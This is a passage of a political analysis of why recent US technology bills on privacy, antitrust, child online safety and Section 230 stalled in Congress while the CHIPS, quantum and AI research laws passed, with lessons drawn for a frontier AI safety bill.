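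Republican opposition continued anyway. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Cantwell's committee, opposed private lawsuits. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold a markup. The committee canceled the markup on June 27, the day it was due to happen, according to the law firm Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024).

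By then, almost any change that won over one opponent alienated someone else. Letting states pass stricter laws might have satisfied California, but Pallone expected it to drive away Republicans. Giving individuals stronger rights to sue helped bring in Cantwell but gave Cruz a reason to object. Removing the discrimination section lost the support of the bill's advocates and did not persuade Republican leaders to allow a vote.

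### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who had voted for the 2022 bill, became chair of the House committee in 2025. He sought agreement among Republicans first and set up a working group with no Democrats. According to Workforce Bulletin's *One Nation, One Privacy Law* (2026), the group received more than 250 written responses and met more than 170 organizations.

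The result was the SECURE Data Act, which Representative John Joyce, another Republican who had backed the 2022 bill, introduced on April 22, 2026. It would allow no private lawsuits, leaving enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. It would also displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. This is broader than the 2022 bill's "covered by", a phrase the Supreme Court has read to displace a state law only where the federal law substantially takes over its subject. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, expected the new wording to displace state consumer privacy laws, data broker registries and possibly some industry-specific laws.

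The bill also offers Democrats less in return for that ceiling. It would let companies collect data relevant to any purpose they disclose to customers, so in practice a company could set its own limits through its privacy policy. The 2022 and 2024 bills would have limited collection to what a product or service needed.

At a hearing on June 3, Guthrie argued that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. The Chamber of Commerce supported the bill's single national standard. State opposition now extended beyond California. Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection objected that the bill would prevent the state legislature from passing stronger laws, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act saying it would limit state from enacting* (2026).

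Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, reported that by late July the bill was stuck in committee with no timetable and that neither party in the Senate treated a general privacy law as an immediate priority. Congress now has only the lame duck session left to pass the bill.

Before the midterms, Kerry suggested that a change of control might encourage a deal in the final weeks of this Congress. Republicans might settle for what they could get before losing power, while Democrats would face two more years of Trump's veto. He noted that similar incentives had not produced a law in earlier Congresses. In January, Democratic chairs will take over the committees and can start again from a bill that sets minimum protections, lets states go further, and allows private lawsuits, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

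### Who is to blame?

Some critics blame the states, especially California. ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, made this case in *No State Should Stand in the Way of Privacy Protections for All* (2022), and Kerry said that Californians' pride in their law was an obstacle to a federal one. This explains much of what happened in 2022 but less of what happened in 2024, when House Republican leaders and Cruz opposed a bill that would have displaced California's law.

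Pallone blames the technology companies. He said the 2026 proposal overrides consumer protections "at the behest of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. But the technology industry widely supported the 2022 bill, although skeptics suspected that it mainly wanted to stop California's law from taking full effect. Business groups probably did more to prevent a deal by opposing private lawsuits, which Republican drafts consistently exclude.

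ITIF now also blames the drafters, arguing that the exceptions in the 2022 and 2024 bills defeated the purpose of one national standard and that the private lawsuits would have been costly. But the 2022 bill had both features and won 53 votes in committee, while the 2026 bill has neither and had not left committee three months after its introduction.

### Which of these problems would an AI bill face?

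Some obstacles were particular to privacy. Disputes over discrimination and abortion drew in groups and members of Congress who would have less reason to fight over catastrophic AI risk. Almost every business holds personal data, so a right to sue over its misuse would expose a large part of the economy to lawsuits. Frontier AI rules would apply to only a handful of companies. California's frontier AI act doesn't let individuals sue for its fines, so a federal bill without private lawsuits would not take that right away from Californians. Sponsors may therefore find the dispute over private lawsuits easier to settle, though Democrats could still ask for a right to sue.

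Preemption would be a problem for any bill that replaces state law, because state officials lose power when they cannot exceed federal rules, even strong ones. California rejected a bill that many experts considered better than its own law. The case for letting states respond to new technology is at least as strong for AI as for privacy. Kohler (2025) described privacy as the nearest precedent for the dispute over state AI laws in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*

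Waiting also makes it harder to pass a federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules. In 2022 the resistance came mainly from California, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to accept a federal law at least as protective as his state's. Kerry expects more legislators and state officials to resist now that many more states have laws to defend. Far fewer states regulate frontier AI, so a federal bill would meet less of this resistance if Congress acted before more states followed California and New York.

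## Why did the antitrust and online platform bills fail?

The privacy bills failed largely because of disputes over state laws and private lawsuits. Those disputes mattered much less for the two antitrust bills that came closest to passing in 2022 and for a child safety bill that won 91 votes in the Senate in 2024, but none of the three became law.

### What the antitrust bills would have required

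In October 2020 a House subcommittee finished a 16-month investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. In a 450-page report, it recommended new laws against conduct it considered anticompetitive. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, then sponsored the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. It would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. The bill could have changed how prominently Amazon displayed its Amazon Basics brand, for example, or how Apple displayed Apple Music on an iPhone.

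*The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (Sykes, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the version of the bill that Klobuchar released in May 2022. To be covered, a platform needed at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, or 100,000 business users, and its owner needed annual sales or a market value above $550 billion, or a billion monthly users worldwide. The platform also had to be a "critical trading partner", able to restrict businesses' access to their own customers. Depending on how courts read that phrase, the bill might have covered services owned by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese company that controlled TikTok.

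The bill listed ten kinds of banned conduct. The government would have had to prove material harm to competition for three of them, including a company favoring its own products. For the other seven, such as restricting users from uninstalling apps, the company would have had to show that there was no such harm. Companies could also have defended a practice as necessary for privacy or security. Only the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could have enforced the law.

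Critics called the size thresholds arbitrary because a company could fall outside the law just because its share price dropped, even if it treated its rivals as before. Frontier AI bills that use computing power and revenue to decide which developers to cover are open to a similar objection.

The Open App Markets Act would have applied to app stores with more than 50 million US users, mainly those of Apple and Google. The version the committee sent to the Senate (U.S. Senate, *Open App Markets Act*, 2022) would have barred store owners from requiring developers to use the store's payment system or using developers' confidential data to compete with them. Owners that also controlled the phone's operating system would have had to let users install apps and rival app stores from other sources. Unlike Klobuchar's bill, it would have let injured developers sue and recover three times their losses.

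The bill would have let app stores break these rules when necessary for security or privacy. The original version required "clear and convincing" evidence for this exception. The committee lowered the standard to a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), which made the exception considerably easier to use.

### Why neither bill reached the floor

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved Klobuchar's bill 16 to 6 in January 2022 and the app store bill 20 to 2 in early February. Each party held 11 seats on the committee, so at least five Republicans voted for Klobuchar's bill and at least nine for the app store bill. The House Judiciary Committee had approved its own version of Klobuchar's bill in June 2021. Neither the full Senate nor the full House voted on either bill.

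*How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades*, in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed explanation, based on 45 interviews with lawmakers, aides, lobbyists, experts and advocates. *Big tech spent $95 million* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022), published by Bloomberg while the outcome was still open, drew on interviews with nearly two dozen people. Many of the interviewees had reasons to blame someone else, so the most reliable points are those on which the bills' supporters and opponents agree.

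Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, decided whether the bills got a vote. In March his office promised to bring them to the floor but told supporters that they had to prove they had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Grassley counted 20 Republicans in favor. Democrats held 50 seats, so if he was right, the bills could have lost ten Democrats and still had 60 votes. But several Republicans withdrew their support, and in July Schumer told donors that Klobuchar's bill didn't have enough votes.

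Klobuchar wanted a vote anyway and was confident that the bill would pass. Her view is plausible, because undecided senators might not have wanted to side with the technology companies in public. The head of a trade group for the companies replied that a bill with enough votes would already be law. Schumer never held a vote, so it is unknown whether the bill would have passed.

A vote also carried risks for Democrats seeking re-election. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Mark Kelly of Arizona asked Senate leaders to delay the bills until after the midterms, while the companies' allies ran ads against them in both states. The Los Angeles Times mentioned that Schumer's daughters worked for Amazon and Meta but gave no evidence that this influenced him. Doubtful vote counts and nervous colleagues are enough to explain his decision.

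The delay hurt the bills because Republicans won the House that November, and their leader, Kevin McCarthy, opposed both the bills and the wider antitrust push. That left sponsors only the last weeks of the Congress to pass them. They tried to add the bills to the year-end spending package and failed.

### Could Klobuchar have saved her bill?

Some senators blamed Klobuchar for refusing to compromise. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had cosponsored the app store bill, complained at its markup that people accused him of being "in the pocket of big tech" whenever he asked a question. He later told allies he no longer supported the bill. Democrats including Chris Coons of Delaware, Patrick Leahy of Vermont and Jon Ossoff of Georgia suggested changes on issues such as privacy and cybersecurity, but found Klobuchar's office unwilling to change much.

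Klobuchar's office said it had made more than 150 changes to the bill, and the public drafts partly support that claim. The May 2022 version excluded telecommunications companies and let platforms refuse technical access that would create a significant cybersecurity risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Senate Revises Antitrust Bill Aimed at Curbing Self-Preferential Conduct by Online Platforms*.

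She had much less room to compromise on content moderation, the rules by which platforms remove or restrict posts, apps and accounts. Her bill would have banned a platform from applying its terms of service differently to similar businesses if that materially harmed competition. In spring 2022, internet law scholars, some of whom had received funding from Google, warned that this could make it harder for platforms to remove misinformation and hate speech.

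Four Democratic senators pressed Klobuchar to amend her bill because they worried that it could expose platforms to legal challenges for removing apps. For example, if Apple had removed a social media app because its users posted threats but kept a similar app, a state attorney general could have accused Apple of enforcing its rules unequally. The attorney general would still have had to prove harm to competition, so most removals would probably have been safe. Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Ron Wyden of Oregon promised to support the bill if Klobuchar changed it.

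Many Republicans, by contrast, believed that platforms suppressed conservative views, and a clause protecting content moderation would have protected the practice they objected to. The Los Angeles Times reported that Klobuchar would lose Republican support if she added the clause and Democratic support if she did not.

The companies' side gave the same account. *AICOA's Failure and the Future of Competition Policy in Congress*, an article on Project DISCO, a blog run by the industry's trade group, called the dispute perhaps the single largest reason the bill failed. The trade group had an interest in blaming the bill's text rather than its members' lobbying, but its explanation matches what reporters heard from people on both sides. The dispute is therefore the best-supported reason that the sponsors struggled to reach 60 votes.

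There is less evidence that Democrats from technology-heavy states stopped the bills. California's senators, Dianne Feinstein and Alex Padilla, had reservations about Klobuchar's bill, but both voted in the Judiciary Committee to advance it. The Democrats named in news accounts as seeking changes or delay came from Arizona, Delaware, Georgia, Hawaii, New Hampshire, Oregon and Vermont. Difficult elections and doubts about the text explain that list better than where the companies are based.

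A frontier AI bill could avoid the fight over content moderation if it dealt only with catastrophic risks. Neither party wants an AI model to help someone build a biological weapon. If the bill also required developers to prevent misinformation or political bias, its sponsors would face Klobuchar's problem, because any wording that pleased one party would probably alienate the other.

### The antitrust measure that passed

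The spending package that left out the two bills did include narrower antitrust provisions. They gave the antitrust agencies more money and resources, and the Los Angeles Times described them as the first expansion of antitrust enforcement in decades. The main provision changed the fees companies pay to notify the government of a planned merger. The top fee rose from $280,000 to $2.25 million, for deals worth at least $5 billion, while fees for the smallest deals fell.

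The fee law did not require any platform to change its products, so companies had little reason to fight it. It also came to a vote as part of a bill that Congress needed to pass to fund the government. For the same reasons, Congress might find it easier to give a federal AI testing office more money than to impose duties on AI developers.

Sponsors have since brought back both of the larger bills, but neither has become law. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and four colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *Open App Markets Act* (2025) in June 2025. Grassley and Klobuchar put forward a 2026 version of the U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, with Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, among the sponsors.

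### Why did a bill with 91 votes in the Senate fail?

Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, would legally require social media platforms to take reasonable care in designing any feature that could foreseeably harm minors, including by contributing to eating disorders, depression or anxiety. The government could therefore challenge a harmful feature even if no law banned it by name.

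The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) as part of a larger package in July 2024, by 91 to 3. House Republican leaders cited free speech concerns and never held a vote, so the bill expired when that Congress ended.

The filibuster cannot explain KOSA's failure, because the bill won 91 Senate votes, far more than cloture requires. The House majority's control over its own agenda is a better explanation. KOSA also fits Binder's finding that policy differences between the chambers increase gridlock, and those differences became easier to see once the House wrote its own bill.

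### The dispute over the duty of care

Supporters say the duty of care regulates products, not speech. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, criticized the House for leaving it out. She said social media companies were asking for their entire industry to have no duty to design safe products, even though they knew of the harms from their own documents.

Opponents answer that a platform cannot know which posts will make a particular teenager's depression worse, so the cheapest way to avoid liability might be to hide most posts about depression, including helpful ones. Paul told the Senate that KOSA would "impose an unprecedented duty of care" and inevitably stifle speech that the First Amendment protects. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, defended his objection.

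KOSA's critics have a stronger argument when a feature's harm depends partly on the content it shows. When a recommendation system shows dieting videos to a girl with an eating disorder, the harm comes partly from the videos. A feed that never ends, by contrast, can keep a child awake whatever the videos are about.

The House chose a weaker standard in its Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026).

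| | KOSA (Senate) | KIDS Act (House) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care in designing features | Adopt reasonable policies to address certain harms |
| Examples of harms | Eating disorders, depression, anxiety | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sale of drugs and alcohol |
| Furthest vote in 2026 | Senate Commerce Committee, unanimous | House, 267 to 117 |

The harms in the House examples mostly involve conduct that is already illegal, so a platform that acts against them is less likely to suppress lawful speech. Free speech groups still objected to the House bill. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the First Amendment doesn't let the government redesign the places people use for speech. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would demand identity documents or face scans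 to find out which users were minors. The House lost the support of KOSA's sponsors and still didn't satisfy these critics.

Legislators drafting an AI bill face a similar choice. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. A general duty like this covers dangers that legislators have not thought of, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until regulators or courts decide. A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it is easier to check. Free speech objections would probably be less of a problem for an AI bill limited to catastrophic risks, though developers could still argue that some limits on a model's answers restrict speech.

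### What happened to the bill in 2025 and 2026?

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA in 2025. The House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills into the KIDS Act and approved it in March 2026 on a party-line vote. In June the committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, negotiated a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. The compromise added privacy protections for minors and let states pass stricter laws, which Pallone said could still include a duty of care.

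The House passed the compromise on June 29 by 267 votes to 117 under suspension of the rules, only 11 votes more than the two-thirds it needed. The change on state law was one of several, so we can't tell how many votes it won. Still, Republican leaders who wanted a federal privacy law to block stricter state laws had accepted a child safety bill that allowed them.

That concession did not win over the Senate. Blumenthal had already called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Blackburn opposed it too, as did Maria Cantwell, who had refused to support the 2022 privacy deal.

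The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA on August 5 (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It also approved rules for AI chatbots that would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to offer family accounts, through which parents could manage their children's use (Birnbaum 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Blackburn had tried that summer to pass KOSA as part of a broader AI package.

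Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent on September 30, and Paul objected. Senators could have overcome his objection through cloture, probably with votes to spare, but that would have taken days of floor time for a bill the House did not want. Members of both chambers described the duty of care as a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), with senators insisting on it and House members refusing any bill that included it.

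By mid-November a different child safety measure had a better chance. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that a proposed amendment to the Senate's defense bill included a measure by Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The measure would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse.

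The Hawley–Durbin bill is much narrower than KOSA. It requires recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known danger, whereas a platform can fail KOSA's reasonable care standard by overlooking one. The Hawley–Durbin bill also concerns abuse that is already a crime, so its sponsors do not have to defend a general power over the design of social media. KOSA will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes it first.

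### Why has Congress not rewritten Section 230?

Section 230, part of a 1996 communications law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It also protects them when they remove posts in good faith. Politicians in both parties attack it, but for opposite reasons. Many Democrats want companies to remove more posts because they think the law lets platforms profit from falsehoods and abuse without being liable for the harm. Many Republicans think it lets platforms censor conservatives without consequences, so they want companies to remove less.

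In 2020 both presidential candidates called for an end to Section 230. Joe Biden complained that it let Facebook spread falsehoods. Donald Trump accused social media companies of censorship. That December he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal the law, but Congress overrode the veto.

A vote to repeal Section 230 could in theory unite these critics, since they would not have to agree on a replacement. But legislators would then have to accept whatever the courts decided. Without the law's protection, some platforms might remove anything risky, angering Republicans, and others might stop moderating, angering Democrats. Bipartisan support for changing a law is therefore a poor guide to whether Congress will change it, unless both parties want to change it in the same direction.

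Frontier AI safety legislation has an advantage over the Big Tech bills because its supporters in both parties want developers to reduce the same dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They may still disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should write them.

### Did the companies' money decide the outcome?

Klobuchar's spokeswoman blamed the bills' failure on hundreds of millions of dollars in spending by technology companies. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between the start of 2021 and early September 2022, according to Edgerton and Birnbaum. By December the two-year total exceeded $100 million, more than the pharmaceutical or defense industries spent. The companies also spent $130 million on advertising, mostly in swing states, while the small technology companies and consumer groups that supported the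 bills spent $2 million on ads.

The $100 million probably includes lobbying on tax, privacy and other subjects, because companies report their total federal lobbying each quarter, not what they spend on each bill. The $2 million leaves out lobbying by Rupert Murdoch's Fox and News Corp, which supported the bills because of a long dispute with Google. Even so, the tech companies clearly had far more money behind them than the bills' supporters did.

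For their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues studied whether the richer side usually wins. They took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and then followed each issue for up to four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60 percent of the issues.

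Each side's money and staff only weakly predicted which side won. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side of an issue, so the two sides tend to have similar resources. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier contests in which the powerful did well, so they often only need to defend it. Supporters of change also have to persuade busy legislators that their issue deserves attention, which is difficult whatever their budget.

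On this evidence, the antitrust bills would probably have struggled even if the companies had spent much less. Industry positions are also a poor predictor of how other technology bills fared. The 2022 privacy bill failed even though much of the industry supported it, and 91 senators voted for KOSA despite opposition from much of the industry. KOSA then died in the House, where free speech groups and Republican leaders also opposed it, so it is hard to tell how much the companies contributed to its failure.

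But the antitrust fight was unlike the typical issues that Baumgartner and colleagues describe. Resources were very unequal, and four rivals with some of the largest lobbying budgets in the country joined forces. A weak average effect doesn't rule out a large one in an extreme case.

The interviews suggest that the money helped the companies tailor their arguments to each party. Lobbyists told Democrats that the bills would hurt marginalized groups and weaken privacy, and told Republicans that they threatened free speech and free markets. Google used former national security officials on its payroll to argue that the bills could endanger the country. Coons said he sympathized with some of the companies' concerns, including that the bills could weaken the United States in its competition with China.

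The advertising probably did more to delay a vote than to change senators' opinions. Hassan and Kelly only had to ask for a postponement, without opposing the bills. Because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, a few months' delay was worth as much to the companies as a defeat on the floor. The dispute over content moderation would have existed without the companies' money, though their funding of scholars and trade groups helped draw attention to it.

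AI developers could use the same strategy against a frontier AI bill, and they can make the argument about China more directly, since the US and Chinese governments both treat advanced AI as a strategic technology. But they may find it harder to unite than the four technology giants did in 2022, when all four expected to lose from the antitrust bills. Frontier AI companies disagree about regulation, and some of the AI money in the 2026 campaigns went to groups that favor safety rules. If that division lasts, sponsors of an AI bill could have support from some of the companies it would bind, which Klobuchar lacked.

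## How did the semiconductor and quantum laws pass?

Chuck Schumer got the CHIPS and Science Act through the Senate by 64 votes to 33 in July 2022, the same month he told donors that Klobuchar's antitrust bill didn't have enough votes. The act gave the semiconductor industry $52 billion, mostly to build factories in the United States, and added tax credits. The antitrust bills faced the same majority leader, evenly divided Senate and 60-vote rule, so the different outcomes must come from the bills themselves or the support behind them.

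### From the first chips bill to the final vote

Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the first chips bill in June 2020. Congress put a version of it into that year's defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill, partly over Section 230, but it became law on January 1, 2021, when the Senate completed the override.

That law created a subsidy program but didn't fund it. Congress usually sets up a program in one law, called an authorization, and pays for it in another, called an appropriation. As Thomas (2022) explains in *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*, the defense bill didn't even set a spending target. Members could therefore support the program without having to find $52 billion.

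Support for the chip subsidies grew in early 2021, but Schumer decided to attach them to a bigger project that he and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had come up with in the Senate gym in 2019. They wanted the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to spend $100 billion over five years on technologies such as AI, so that the United States would stay ahead of China. Schumer hoped that the popular subsidies would help the whole package pass. The Senate passed it 68 to 32 in June 2021.

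The House then wrote its own version, which focused less on China and did more to protect basic science. It also contained provisions unrelated to innovation that Republicans considered partisan, and only one House Republican voted for it in February 2022. The two chambers' disagreements over research didn't follow party lines, and negotiators settled most of them. Trade and foreign policy provisions caused the strongest disagreements.

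On June 30, 2022, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell threatened to stop the talks unless Democrats gave up a separate climate, health and tax bill. Democrats planned to pass that bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans carried out the threat within days. According to Akin Gump's *Senate Passes Chips-Plus Package, House Passage Imminent* (2022), it looked as if Congress might abandon the negotiators' work altogether.

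Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote Democrats needed to pass the reconciliation bill, accidentally rescued the chips bill by announcing that he would support only a narrow health care bill. Enough Republicans then agreed to go ahead with the chips bill. Senators dropped the most disputed provisions and kept the subsidies and most of the compromise on research.

They also saved time by putting the new text into an old bill for funding Congress's operations, as the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022) shows. The House had already passed that bill, so the text did not have to go through committee again, and Senate rules did not let opponents filibuster the motion to take it up. Opponents could still filibuster the text, but 64 senators voted to end debate on July 26, four more than the 60 needed.

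The Senate passed the bill the next day. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, including McConnell, and Bernie Sanders was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against it, according to Roll Call's *Semiconductor, science bill passes Senate, heads to House* (2022).

A few hours later, Schumer and Manchin announced that they had agreed to a reconciliation bill after all, with $369 billion for climate-related spending. Cornyn called it a betrayal. House Republican leaders responded by urging their members to vote against the chips bill, and Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, voted no even though he had helped write it. The House still passed it on July 28 by 243 to 187, with 24 Republican votes, and President Biden signed it on August 9.

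The timing probably mattered a great deal. If Manchin's deal had come out two days earlier, five Republican defections would have been enough to sustain a filibuster. The chips bill nearly failed over unrelated disputes about taxes and climate policy. McConnell could use it as leverage because Democrats wanted it so badly. A frontier AI bill that one party wants much more than the other could be used the same way.

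### What won the votes?

Voters could see the semiconductor shortage during the pandemic, when carmakers stopped production lines because they couldn't get chips, which also go into phones, medical equipment and weapons. Congress created the semiconductor program before the shortage became a major political issue but funded it only afterwards, so the shortage seems to have done more to secure the funding than to start the program. Even with public pressure, the funding took another 18 months to pass.

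Members of both parties named competition with China as their main motive for acting, according to Vidal Bustamante and Calidas (2024) in *Unraveling the Political Dynamics Shaping the U.S. Strategy for Technology Leadership*. Calidas had been Senator Klobuchar's chief of staff. Supporters of the semiconductor bill often pointed out that the US share of world chip manufacturing had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2022.

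The same argument that helps a bill to build up an American industry hurts a bill to restrain one, and technology companies used it against Klobuchar's antitrust bill.

Vidal Bustamante and Calidas doubt that national security can hold a coalition together without economic benefits. The House Republicans who voted for the semiconductor law came mainly from states such as Ohio, Texas and Michigan, where voters expected new factories. Trump asked Congress to repeal the law in March 2025, but Congress didn't, partly because of those factories.

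The chipmakers wanted the law. Intel postponed the groundbreaking for its Ohio plants in June 2022 because Congress hadn't provided the money. The administration warned that companies would take their investments overseas, according to The Washington Times (2022). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked Congress to act by August 4. The companies stood to gain from the threat, and it's hard to know how many would have carried it out, but it gave Congress a deadline.

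The opponents had no comparable organization. Sanders and a few others on the left saw the subsidies as a giveaway to profitable corporations, and free-market conservatives objected to the government picking winners. Both groups opposed the law on principle, but neither stood to lose a business because of it. By contrast, Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta believed they would lose a great deal from the antitrust bills and spent heavily to oppose them.

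Much of the bill also cost nothing at first. News reports put its size at $280 billion, but most of that was authorization for research, which left later Congresses to decide whether to pay. Members could therefore vote for an ambitious total without making most of the difficult budget choices. Vidal Bustamante and Calidas note that actual research funding fell well short of what the law authorized.

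One law can't show which of these advantages mattered most. The quantum law, which passed four years earlier, had only some of them.

### Why did Congress fund quantum research?

Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. A powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects digital information. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 authorized about $1.2 billion over five years for research at three federal agencies: the National Science Foundation, the Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The act also requires a strategic plan to direct federal quantum research, according to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026).

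The Senate passed the act by unanimous consent, and the House approved the Senate's version on December 19, 2018, by 348 to 11. Trump signed it two days later. Democrats had just won control of the House, and Congress was in a lame duck session like the present one.

The quantum law passed without a shortage to make it urgent, and few voters had heard of quantum research. Like the semiconductor law, it had the argument about China and a supportive industry behind it, and its benefits reached several states. The Energy Department later set up five research centers under laboratories in Illinois, New York, California and Tennessee. A law can therefore pass without a visible crisis when it only funds research, costs little and doesn't require any company to change what it does.

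Congress has found it much harder to renew the quantum law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved a renewal in 2023, but senators didn't introduce theirs until December 2024, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Senators introduce quantum reauthorization bill with little time left in this* (2024). Lucas, who sponsored the House bill, said an earlier start in the Senate would have helped. Both bills expired a few weeks later.

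Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to reauthorize the National Quantum Initiative in January 2026. It covers research centers, testing facilities, training and prizes. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on April 14, according to Young's office in *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes* (2026). The House Science Committee approved its own version by voice vote the same month. Quantum Computing Report's *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization* noted that the chambers still had to resolve several differences.

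The renewal had not become law by early December 2026, and there was no report of a floor vote in either chamber. Unless Congress passes it before January 3, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Congress has probably delayed the renewal because little happens if it waits. The spending authorizations ended in fall 2023, but the program's legal authority runs until December 2029, and Congress can keep funding a program after its authorization lapses. In November 2025 the Energy Department committed $625 million to its five centers. CyberScoop's *The US wants its quantum lead to turn into factories and supply* (2026) reports that the government has also signed letters of intent with nine companies, involving more than $2 billion of investment in quantum technology. Organized opposition can't explain the delay, since nobody voted against the renewal in either committee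 that took a recorded position in 2023 or 2026.

The chips bill had an industry pressing for quick passage and a majority leader, Schumer, who had made it his own project. The quantum renewal has sponsors in both parties, including Schumer, but no deadline after which delay would do serious harm, and without one even an uncontroversial bill can wait years for a vote.

### What did Congress do about AI in 2021?

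The defense bill that created the chips program also contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Lucas and Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, had introduced it as a separate bill in March 2020. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, authorized a network of research institutes and created a committee of outside advisers. It also started the planning for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers the computing power that only large companies can normally afford.

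The act dealt with AI risk mainly by asking NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing it, which NIST published in January 2023. A voluntary standard can gain legal force later. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, offered companies a defense in some cases if they followed the framework.

The AI act passed with little controversy for much the same reasons as the quantum law. It funded research and asked agencies to work together, but did not regulate AI companies' products. Because it was part of the defense bill, it also didn't need separate floor time. Trump vetoed the defense bill, but two-thirds majorities in Congress voted to override him on the whole bill, so the AI act became law with it.

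### Why is it easier to give money than to impose rules?

The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued that the kind of policy at stake shapes the politics around it. In *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory* (1964), he separated distributive policies from regulatory ones. A distributive policy hands out benefits that the government can divide into many small pieces, such as research grants, harbor improvements or defense contracts. Taxpayers share the cost so widely that few of them notice their part. A regulatory policy tells an identifiable group what it must or may not do, so that group knows it will bear the cost. (Lowi's third type, redistributive policy, moves money or power between broad social classes and matters less here.)

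The two kinds of policy lead to different bargaining. If a senator from Idaho wants a research center, sponsors can add one without taking anything away from Ohio. Members who want different projects can support each other's, and the bill grows until it has enough votes. Sponsors of a regulatory bill can't do this so easily. If a bill requires Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, an exception that satisfies Apple takes away much of what the bill's supporters wanted.

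James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, argued that when a law's benefits go to a few and its costs fall on everyone, the beneficiaries lobby and few others do. Chip subsidies fit this pattern, but frontier AI rules reverse it. A handful of developers would bear the costs, while everyone would benefit from a lower chance of catastrophe. Unlike a chip factory, that benefit would be almost impossible for a senator to show voters, because nobody can point to a cyberattack that a safety test prevented.

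Lowi's categories overlap in practice. A company that takes CHIPS and Science Act money may not significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The Biden administration also asked applicants to consider issues such as childcare for workers, and Cornyn complained that Congress had not put those conditions in the law. The conditions caused friction, as regulation usually does. But a chipmaker that disliked them could turn down the subsidy, while a developer could not opt out of a frontier AI safety law.

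A more serious objection is that the labels can become circular if people call a law distributive because it passed easily. Bills can be classified in advance by whether they would make any company do something it would otherwise refuse to do. The quantum act would not have, while the antitrust bills, KOSA and the privacy bills all would have, and none of those bills passed.

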